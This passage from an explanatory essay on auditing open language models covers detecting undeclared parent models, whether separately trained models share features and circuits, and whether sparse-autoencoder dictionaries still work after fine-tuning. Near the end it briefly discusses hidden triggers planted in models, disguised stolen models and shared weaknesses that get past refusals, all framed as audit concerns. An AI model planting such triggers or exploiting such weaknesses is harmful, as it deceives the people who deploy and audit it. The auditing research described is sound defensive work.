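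Even the number of recorded links is uncertain. Cebrian reports 3.02 million for a snapshot of the same size as the one in which Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links. Cebrian's figure also includes adapters, quantized copies and merges, but it comes to 1.6 links per model, which is high for a site where so many models declare no relatives.

### Recovering an undeclared parent

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can test whether it is related to a candidate parent by comparing their outputs. Ivica Nikolic, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena published such a test in 2025. A fine-tuned model tends to agree with its parent on what comes next in a text more often than unrelated models agree with each other. The auditor counts agreements over many prompts and checks whether the count is too high to be chance. She usually has many candidate parents, so she must also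 correct for the number of comparisons. At a 1% false-positive rate, 2,400 comparisons with unrelated models would produce about 24 false matches.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran this test on 176 language models. It detected 146 of 160 true relationships and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons between unrelated models. This is accurate enough for checking a short list of candidates, but an auditor who compared one chatbot with all 2,875 models that account for half of downloads should expect about one false match. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single observed error.

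A chatbot may also have several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that looks for a set of ancestors. In one test case, the method has to pick out a model's parent and grandparent from a group that also includes eight unrelated models. All the models in the test collection have fewer than 3 billion parameters.

Similarity scores between two related models are the same in both directions, so they can't show which is the parent. Li and colleagues identify the parent using another model from the same family, which they call a witness. The method needs the models' weights but no prompts or training.

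Let $p$ be a parent, and let $i$ and $j$ be two models fine-tuned from it. Treat all the weights of a model as one long list of numbers, $\theta$. Fine-tuning adds an update to the list, so $\theta_i = \theta_p + u_i$ and $\theta_j = \theta_p + u_j$. Now pick one model as the anchor, $a$. Subtract its weights from those of the other two models, $b$ and $c$, to get the differences $d_b$ and $d_c$, which point from the anchor to each of them. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two:

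$$C(a; b, c) = \frac{d_b \cdot d_c}{\|d_b\|\,\|d_c\|}$$

Suppose the two updates are equal in size and unrelated, which means they are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. If the parent is at $(0,0)$ and the children are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the directions from the parent to the children are at right angles, so the overlap is 0. From the first child, the parent lies in the direction $(-1,0)$ and the other child in the direction $(-1,1)$. Those directions are 45 degrees apart, so the overlap is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. It is high because going from the first child to the other involves undoing the first child's update, which is also the way back to the parent.

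To tell which of two related models is the parent, the auditor computes the overlap from each, using the witness as the third point, and picks the model with the lower overlap. Li and colleagues compute the overlap separately for each weight matrix and average the results. By the same geometry, the siblings in the example are 1.41 times as far from each other as from their parent, the reverse of the pattern in the metadata.

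The rule can fail. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two updates and $\lambda = \|u_i\|/\|u_j\|$ their relative size, where $i$ is the child in question and $j$ the witness. Then

$$C(p; i, j) = \rho, \qquad C(i; p, j) = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

and the child has the higher score only if $\rho < \lambda/2$. If the child moved a tenth as far as the witness ($\lambda = 0.1$) and the updates are slightly aligned ($\rho = 0.1$), the overlap is 0.1 at the parent and 0 at the child, so the auditor would pick the wrong model. Such cases were rare in the data. The median of $\rho/\lambda$ was 0.0008, far below the limit of 0.5.

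The 176 models came from 16 families, each with one base model. With one witness, the method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions, against 76.9% for an earlier rule that picks the model with the smaller weights as the parent. It did better on ordinary fine-tunes (96.2%) than on models trained on preference judgements or other rewards (91.4%). Of its 73 errors, 34 were in the SmolLM2-135M family. Averaging over every available witness raised accuracy to 99.4%.

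These scores depend on the labels, which Li and colleagues took from declared Hugging Face metadata. If a publisher named the wrong parent, a correct answer would count as an error. The scores also may not apply to models whose publishers hide their origin, since those publishers may have altered the weights on purpose, and the paper does not test deliberate tampering. A small test that did not rely on metadata is reassuring. Li and colleagues fine-tuned five models themselves, each on three datasets in a known order, and the method put the versions in the right order every time.

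To use the method, an auditor needs the weights of both models and of at least one relative, and she must already know that they belong to the same family. Given a merge of two models from one family, the method usually places the merge below their shared base, but it can't identify the models that were merged. It is weaker at telling a parent–child pair from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of pair) of 82.4%. An auditor who mistakes a sibling of her model for its parent and reuses research on that sibling may credit her model with properties that only the sibling's training produced.

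Some publishers may lie about a model's origin. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model to disguise it, and a developer who falsely claims that someone else's successful model descends from theirs. Their check needs the parent's weights $\theta_P$, the child's weights $\theta_C$, and the parent's weights before its own training, $\theta_0$. From these they build a further network with weights

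$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C$$

This network is meant to contain what the child lost or altered in fine-tuning. If the claim is true, the knowledge the child kept from the parent and the knowledge in this network should add up to the parent's knowledge, which the researchers estimate from the models' responses to test inputs. Since the method needs the parent's starting weights, it is better suited to a dispute in which the owner supplies evidence than to a survey of thousands of models.

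### Applying a finding about a parent

The phone company's engineer knows her assistant's parent model because she downloaded it. She still needs to check which version she downloaded, since the published dictionary may describe the developer's original and hers may be a 4-bit copy from an intermediary. An auditor outside the company would have to ask, or run a black-box test against a short list of plausible parents. An auditor with the weights could also check which model came first.

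A researcher who finds a flaw in a parent model has to warn the people who use its descendants. For Qwen, she could start with the 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, but she couldn't contact the owners of private or undeclared derivatives, so she couldn't say how many systems have the flaw. Likewise, nobody can confirm that a safety finding about the parent still holds in a derivative they don't know exists.

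Even when a model's parent is confirmed, the record usually includes little about what fine-tuning changed. Training data is available for a minority of downloads, so an auditor will often have to look for the changes in the model itself.

Counting by family also makes the number of parents look smaller than it is. Qwen is a brand with more than 460 open models, according to Fortune, and its 151,448 derivatives do not share one ancestor. Laufer and colleagues put Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B in separate families because each is a separate base model. Researchers can't simply apply a dictionary for one to the other's activations, so even within a single brand, how far a study's findings extend depends on how similar separately trained models are internally.

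## Whether separately trained foundation models share features and circuits

Suppose the phone company builds next year's assistant on a Qwen model instead of a Llama model. A different company trained Qwen, starting from different random weights and using different text. Published research on Llama will help the engineer only if the two models represent the same concepts and process them in similar ways. The claim that separately trained models learn the same features and circuits is called universality.

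### Early comparisons and toy problems

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained several networks separately and compared their neurons individually and in groups. They counted two networks as convergent if individual features matched, or if groups of features spanned similar low-dimensional spaces without any single feature matching. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues found that the early layers of many image models contain the same detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, produced by analogous circuits.

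These comparisons could not establish whether two whole networks compute in the same way, because nobody knew the full computation in either. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, therefore chose a task simple enough that they could reverse-engineer the networks trained on it. In their main example, the network receives two reorderings of five objects and must output the one reordering, out of 120, that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

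According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network solves this with matrices. It converts the two reorderings $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the reordering that undoes $c$, and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, undoing it puts every object back in its place. The matrix is then the identity, which has the largest possible trace.

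Several different sets of matrices can play the role of $\rho$, and a network can use any selection of them. The main network used two of the six non-trivial sets, and those two explained 84.8% of the variance in its outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues changed the random seed or the training settings, networks used different sets, and learned them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that weak universality is true here and strong universality is false. By weak universality they mean that networks follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily, and by strong universality that the same features and circuits appear in every similarly trained model. A researcher who had studied one of these networks would know what to look for in the next, but would still have to look. (As mentioned earlier, other researchers later disputed whether this account of the algorithm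 is complete.)

Networks can also differ in the algorithm they learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. All the networks in their main comparison placed the numbers around circles, with number $a$ at angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/59$ and the whole number $k$ sets the spacing.

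The algorithm they call the Clock adds the two angles and reads off the result. The one they call the Pizza averages the two points instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line a midpoint is closest to. For 6 and 7 the midpoint is far from the centre and easy to place. For 10 and 3 it is about a quarter of the way out. For 4 and 10, which are opposite each other, it is exactly at the centre, as it is for 1 and 7, and the network cannot tell the two sums apart. The strength of the signal for a candidate answer $c$ is therefore

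$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Zhong and colleagues checked these formulas against the outputs of a network whose attention they had held constant. With each of its circles isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. A single circle handled some sums poorly, and the network compensated by using several at once, getting 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. A standard network with working attention used the Clock. When Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the networks and the strength of attention, the preferred algorithm switched abruptly, and some networks ran several imperfect versions at once.

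A tool that looks for circles in the number representations would work on both Clock and Pizza networks, but an explanation of one would be wrong about the other, including about which sums are hardest for it. Still, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. In a Pizza network, one group of neurons favours answers spaced about four apart, and other groups favour other spacings. Together the groups single out one answer, much as the remainders after dividing by several numbers can identify a number. Clock networks show the same pattern. Whether the two networks "share an algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. An auditor trying to predict where a network will fail needs the more detailed one.

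### Neurons in retrained language models

Language models are too large for a complete account of this kind, so researchers compare their parts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compares five GPT-2 models that differed in their initial random seed. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through all five and correlated every neuron's activity with that of every neuron in the other models. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs as a counterpart in the other models.

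Few neurons were universal, but most of those were unusually easy to interpret, and they fell into a small number of families. For example, some switched off an attention head, changed how uncertain the model was about the next token, or made a particular set of tokens more or less likely.

The low percentage probably understates how much the models share. Two models could have the same feature but spread it over their neurons differently. Dictionaries avoid this problem because they identify directions rather than single neurons. But a dictionary is itself a trained network, so it may add differences of its own.

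### When two dictionaries disagree about one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the features of two sparse autoencoders differ when only their random starting weights differ. They trained both on activations from the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. An algorithm paired each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

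By this test the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had a clear meaning, so one training run misses concepts that another would find.

The model was the same in every comparison, so the disagreement came from the method, which also affects comparisons between models. In 2024 Michael Lan and colleagues compared separate language models by training a dictionary for each and pairing features that were active on the same text. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method finds partners for only a minority of features. But if two dictionaries for Llama share only 30% of their features, Llama and Qwen may be very similar even if their dictionaries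 share only 25%. The useful figure is the match between models relative to the match between two dictionaries for one model, measured in the same way.

Researchers worked out the toy networks' algorithms from the weights and outputs without training a dictionary, so the difference between the Clock and Pizza algorithms is in the networks and did not come from dictionary training.

How much dictionaries disagree also depends on how researchers train them. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries agreed less when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. Dictionaries trained with the penalty on feature strengths described earlier agreed more than those trained with TopK, a newer method that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older kind, had found more than 90% of features in common.

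In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature in one dictionary, counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions. Most features had a match in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none.

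The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their automatically written descriptions were also more likely to mention word fragments (38.9% compared with 11.3%). Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable features did not match individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space from one run to the next, just as two maps of a town square can cover the same ground with different axes. Li, Yosinski and colleagues allowed for this kind of agreement in their original definition. The agreement is fairly loose, however, because the region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space.

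Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and initialized a new dictionary with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. This method would suit a shared parent model, since the extra runs would be needed only once.

Unstable features matter little on average over ordinary text, but they may matter for safety. A hidden trigger is rare in ordinary text and may be just an odd string of characters, so a dictionary that keeps only stable features might leave out the feature that responds to it. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test this.

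### Moving dictionaries between models

One way round the disagreement between dictionaries is to train a dictionary on one model and carry it over to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues, in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with an affine map, which multiplies one model's activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If $h$ is the smaller model's activation for a token and $h'$ is the larger model's, the map is fitted so that

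$$h' \approx Mh + m$$

Now suppose that a dictionary writes $h$ as a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$, plus a constant $b$. Substituting this into the map gives

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad h' \approx \sum_i f_i\,(M d_i) + (Mb + m)$$

so the direction for the same feature in the larger model is $Md_i$. To read feature strengths from the larger model directly, a researcher also needs a map in the other direction, which lets her move the encoder.

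Chen and colleagues found that small and large models had highly similar representations. Initializing a larger model's dictionary with one transferred from a smaller model reduced the compute needed to train it by up to 50%. Transferred probes and steering vectors performed about as well as those made for the larger model. Features for meaning transferred noticeably differently from features for text structure, so a single average score would hide some of the variation.

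This could help with brands that contain many separately trained base models. If the map works between two sizes of Qwen, researchers could train a dictionary on the small model, which takes less compute, and adapt it to the large one. Mapping between different developers' models is harder because the models split text into different tokens and may have quite different designs.

Ognev and colleagues built a single dictionary for models from several developers. They used base models of about one billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of features, so feature 512 is meant to stand for the same concept in each. The software matches up spans of tokens that cover the same text. Training sometimes selects the active features using all four models together and sometimes using one model alone.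 The features selected for one model must also help reconstruct the activations of the others.

The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in activations when run on one model at a time, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained separately for each model. On the same piece of text, an average of 59 of each model's 128 strongest features were common to all four models.

Some of this result could come from the method, because the training rewards agreement and a joint dictionary can make different models look alike. To test this, Ognev and colleagues froze the feature list and attached models that had not been used to make it, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. When they left out each of the four families in turn and attached it later, the dictionary did on average 98% as well as one made for the attached model alone. For Hunyuan-1.8B, from the Chinese company Tencent,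 the joint dictionary did slightly better than the model's own.

They also tried Qwen3.5-2B, which is not an ordinary transformer. Three out of every four of its blocks use linear attention, which passes information between tokens with less computation. With a newly trained encoder and decoder, it reached 97% of the performance of its own dictionary. Without them, a simple linear alignment to one of the original models reached only 67% for Qwen3.5 and 69% for Gemma. So an off-the-shelf dictionary would need some new training to work across model families, but its features would not have to be labelled again.

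The attachment test is good evidence that the new models contain the information the features represent. An encoder of this kind can do little more than take weighted sums of the activation, so it could not easily produce a concept that was missing. But, as with a probe, the test does not show that the models use that information.

The evidence that shared features have the same effects in different models is weaker. Ognev and colleagues scored how closely each feature was tied to a model's outputs, and the scores had a correlation of 0.48 between models. Steering with the same feature pushed every model towards the same concept, but features that detect particular tokens never steered any of them. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share a vocabulary of features but partly differ in what they compute with it. This would give the phone company's engineer a reason to reuse a feature's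 label on a new parent model but repeat any experiment on its effects.

Most features also had no reliable label to transfer. A shared label described a feature clearly enough in a given model to pass the researchers' threshold in only 10.6% of cases, similar to the 4–10% for separate dictionaries. Labels that passed in at least one model usually described the feature clearly in the others too, with an average score of 0.85 out of 1.

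The models tested all had at most about two billion parameters and were trained on English text. None was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's specialised parts, called experts. DeepSeek's R1 and many other large open-weight models have this design. Their features may not match those of ordinary transformers, because different experts might handle the same concept in different contexts.

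### Do all models converge as they improve?

If models become more alike as they improve, these gaps might close without much work. In their 2024 Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and see more data, their internal representations converge towards a common representation of the world, whether the networks learn from text, images or something else.

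To test it, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten most similar items according to each model and measured the overlap:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in model $a$. If the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a bridge in the vision model and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model have three items in common, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more closely with vision models.

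Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that size alone can create part of this trend. Some similarity measures give higher scores to models with longer activations, even when the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and a model with more layers has more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which image many times over, to see what scores unrelated models would get. With $\tau$ as the score that unrelated models rarely exceed, the corrected score is

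$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

An observed score of 0.3 on a scale that ends at 1 becomes 0.125 if $\tau$ is 0.2, and zero if $\tau$ is 0.3 or more.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall layout, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

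Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the surviving agreement is fine-grained. When each item's ten nearest neighbours come from a collection of only 1,024, two models can agree because there is nothing closer to choose. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The models agreed on broad categories, such as cars, but not on which cars were most alike. Recent language models also no longer followed the upward trend on reasoning benchmarks.

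These criticisms mostly concern the comparison between images and text. A smaller result from Koepke and colleagues is more relevant to an auditor of language models. Six language models from different families ranked the similarities between captions of same-category images almost identically, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. Pairs of models of the same type also kept much of their overlap in the larger collections. So language models from different developers seem to arrange at least this kind of text in much the same way, which fits Ognev and colleagues' results.

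Two networks can arrange their representations similarly and still compute differently. Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers around circles, but they compute with them differently. The similarity is also hard to use for transferring tools, because an engineer moving a dictionary between models needs to know which layer to attach it to. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) points out that reporting only the best match over all pairs of layers hides the layers where the agreement arises.

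*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a convergence theorem for models that learn by predicting the representation of one part or view of an input from another. If two such models learn from different views of the same world, and their training examples pair up the same states of that world, their solutions are identical up to a rotation. A dictionary could then move between them exactly, by rotating every feature direction. The theorem gives little assurance about Llama and Qwen, because language models learn by predicting the next token, which the paper finds is a very inefficient way to reach agreement with vision models.

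### Evidence that would make a few families enough

Barez and colleagues judge that there is reasonable support for the claim that algorithms and patterns recur across models, but less for the claim that models converge to the same internal representations. They write that if only the algorithms recur, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to another.

In a stronger test, researchers could study four widely adapted model families, such as Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, write down the features and circuits they expect to find in a fifth, such as DeepSeek, and then check. They would repeat this with each family held out in turn. The test would need models of the size people deploy, including mixture-of-experts models. It would also need two training runs of one model that differ only in the random seed, to show how much agreement to expect from the same recipe.

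For the tools to succeed, a dictionary built from four model families and attached to a fifth would have to recover nearly as many of the fifth's features as a second dictionary trained on the fifth would. Its labels would have to cover most features, not only the clearest tenth. Researchers would also have to look for features that only the fifth family has, since comparisons of models from different developers have found some, and a shared list could easily omit them.

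To test whether an explanation carries over from one model to another, researchers would have to predict the result of an intervention on the second model, such as how much removing the refusal direction changes its answers to a fixed set of requests. A correct prediction would show that the mechanism is the same in the respects that matter for that behaviour. The correlations of about 0.5 in Ognev and colleagues' study suggest that many such predictions would currently fail.

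Safety findings need the hardest version of the test. Showing that four families have no hidden trigger is almost no evidence about a fifth, because someone may have deliberately put one there. A weakness shared by all four, such as a kind of request that gets past refusals, is easier to predict in the fifth. If such predictions held up in family after family, an auditor could start with a list of known weaknesses when a new base model appeared, but would still have to search for weaknesses that no earlier model had.

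## Whether a dictionary of features learned on the base model still works after fine-tuning

Ognev and colleagues had to train a new encoder and decoder to attach a shared dictionary to a model from a new family. A fine-tuned model should be an easier case, because it starts from its parent's weights. An engineer can run the parent's dictionary on it without new training and measure how much worse the dictionary works than on the parent.

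The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

As before, $x$ is an activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction; $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means the dictionary does no better than always guessing the average. The engineer can also replace the real activation with the reconstruction in the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. This shows whether the model was using what the dictionary missed.

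### Early tests on chat models

In 2024 researchers trained dictionaries on a middle layer of three small base models and their chat versions, then tested each dictionary on the other version of its model. On ordinary pretraining text, the dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B explained 68.1% of the variance in the base model's activations and 60.9% in the chat model's, where the chat model's own dictionary explained 69.2%. Replacing the chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction raised its prediction error by 0.10 nats, only slightly more than the 0.08 nats added by the chat dictionary's reconstruction. But the base dictionary was less sparse on the chat model, with an average of 126 active features per token, against 95 on the base model. Results for Qwen1.5-0.5B were similar.

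These figures leave out tokens with extremely large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total. Most are line breaks or the marker that opens a text. When the researchers included them, the variance that the base dictionary explained in the chat model fell to 32.2%. Training the base dictionary further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations raised this to 65.4%, outliers included, compared with 69.4% for a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

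The repair used 1/160 as many tokens as full training. If compute falls in proportion, and a full set of dictionaries takes the 2,000 GPU-hours assumed earlier, a repair would take about 12.5 GPU-hours. Repairing the dictionaries for a thousand fine-tunes would then take 12,500 GPU-hours, compared with two million to train a separate set for each.

The base model's dictionary failed on the first version of Gemma 2B after instruction training, which had moved the weights unusually far. Students on an AI safety course then tried models fine-tuned for narrower tasks. On a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned for mathematics, the base dictionary explained 58% of the variance, down from 68%, and did almost no extra harm to the model's predictions. On a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned to write Python, the base dictionary's squared error was more than eleven times that of always guessing the average activation.

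The Python model was fine-tuned from Gemma's chat version, so it was two stages of training away from the base model the dictionary was learned on. The chat stage alone broke the dictionary, so the students' test can't measure how much worse the Python training made it. Derivatives like this are common, as the Qwen 2.5-7B family showed.

### Separating the text from the weights

A chat model has different weights from its base model, and people also use it on different text. A dictionary trained on web pages might do badly on conversations even if the weights had never changed. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects using six models: Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion. For each base model, they trained dictionaries at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the network. Each dictionary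 had 65,536 features, used 100 of them per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. They also trained dictionaries on the chat models, using conversations, to see how well a purpose-built dictionary would do.

| Dictionary from | Run on | Text | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | Web text | Starting point |
| Base model | Base model | Conversations | About 5 points more |
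| Base model | Chat model | Conversations | A further 2–3 points |
| Chat model | Chat model | Conversations | About 9 points less than the row above |

Galichin and colleagues give these losses as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points. About two-thirds of the base dictionary's total loss of 7 to 8 points came from the text. This helps someone who wants to study only the parent, because training the parent's dictionary once on conversations as well as web pages can reduce that part of the loss for all the derivatives. Each derivative would need its own repair for the 2 to 3 points that come from the weights.

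The exact split between the effects of the text and the weights may depend on which is changed first. Galichin and colleagues changed the text first and did not report the base dictionary's score on a chat model reading web text. In the 2024 test on Mistral, changing the model first lowered the score by about 7 points, and then changing the text lowered it by another 9 on users' messages and 11 on the model's replies. The weights mattered more there than in Galichin's models, but still less than the text.

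The two Qwen models lost very little in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make its base and chat versions more alike. That is plausible, but the way they measured the loss could also explain the result.

The reason is the same kind of outlier that caused trouble in 2024. Many models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few positions of the activation on certain tokens. As Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show, these can make nearly all the variance lie along one direction. A dictionary reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, and its good score then hides mistakes everywhere else. If $w_1$ is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then

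$$\frac{\text{FVU outside that direction}}{\text{reported FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

Their dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Galichin and colleagues left out the markers that open and close a text. In Llama-3.1-8B this should remove most of the problem, because Delisle and Tan found that skipping the first token cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so a dictionary could lose 10 points on everything outside the dominant direction and its reported score would fall by only 0.03 points. Qwen's small loss may therefore mean that its dictionaries transfer unusually well, or only that the measure barely reflects the damage. Repeating the test with the dominant direction removed would show which. Until then, the results for Llama are the most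 reliable of the six.

### The same dictionary with different features active

A dictionary might transfer simply because fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran each base model and its chat version on the same 10 million tokens of web text and compared their activations token by token. The activations were close for most tokens, but their cosine similarity was below 0.9 for 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers.

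The explained ratio compares the dictionary's error on the chat model's activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})}$$

The ratio is the mean squared error (MSE) between the dictionary's reconstruction and the chat activation, divided by the MSE between the base and chat activations. If the first is 4 and the second is 10, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

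This test is fairly easy to pass. When two vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least 19% of the squared length of either one ($1 - 0.9^2$). So any dictionary that misses less than 19% of the chat activation's squared length must score below 1. Still, the result shows that the dictionary works on the tokens that fine-tuning changed most, where failure was most likely.

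The intersection ratio counts how many features are active in both models on the same token, as a share of those active in either:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

Each dictionary uses 100 features per token. If $s$ of them are active in both models, then $200 - s$ are active in at least one, and the ratio of shared features to all active features is $s/(200-s)$. A ratio of 0.2 gives $s \approx 33$, so only about 33 of the 100 features active in the base model on that token are also active in the chat model, and different features replace the other 67. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, which corresponds to about 18 to 67 shared features.

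Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly recombines existing concepts rather than creating new ones. Their ratio probably overstates the drift somewhat, because it counts weak and strong features equally. Only the top 100 features count, so a small shift in the activation can drop the feature in 100th place. They also picked these tokens because the activations differed, so some change in the active features was inevitable. A useful comparison would be the overlap between two base-model activations that are as far apart as these are.

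Even with that allowance, the features carry over much better than the knowledge of when they are active. The phone company's engineer could use the base model's dictionary to break down her assistant's activations and lose little. But if a feature's published label is "angry customer", based on the texts that activated it most strongly in the base model, she can't assume that it still responds to angry customers, or that it ignores calm ones, without running the assistant on some examples. In Gemma-2-2B, only 5 of the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model were also among the top 64 in the base model.

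Checking a few features takes little work, since it only requires running the assistant on text and recording which tokens activate each one. Checking a whole dictionary takes more, because a person or a model has to read the examples and write 65,536 new labels. An alarm built on one of these features has the weakness that Barez and colleagues described, because it still uses the threshold chosen for the base model.

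### Repairing the parent's dictionary or training a new one

Google DeepMind has moved towards adapting base-model dictionaries to chat models by training them further. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a large set of dictionaries for Gemma 2. Nearly all were for the base models, with one set for the 9-billion-parameter chat model as a comparison. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, includes a chat-model version of every dictionary. The team made these by continuing to train the base model's dictionaries on users' prompts and Gemma's replies. According to McDougall and colleagues, this is faster than starting from scratch and allows the base and chat dictionaries to be compared directly.

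The ability to compare dictionaries matters because Paulo and Belrose found that two trained separately can disagree even about the same unchanged model. Delisle and Tan ranked a dictionary's features by how much worse the model predicts the next token when each feature is set to zero. They then checked whether the top 50 also appeared in a second dictionary, trained on the same model from a different random start. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 6% of the top 50 had a match.

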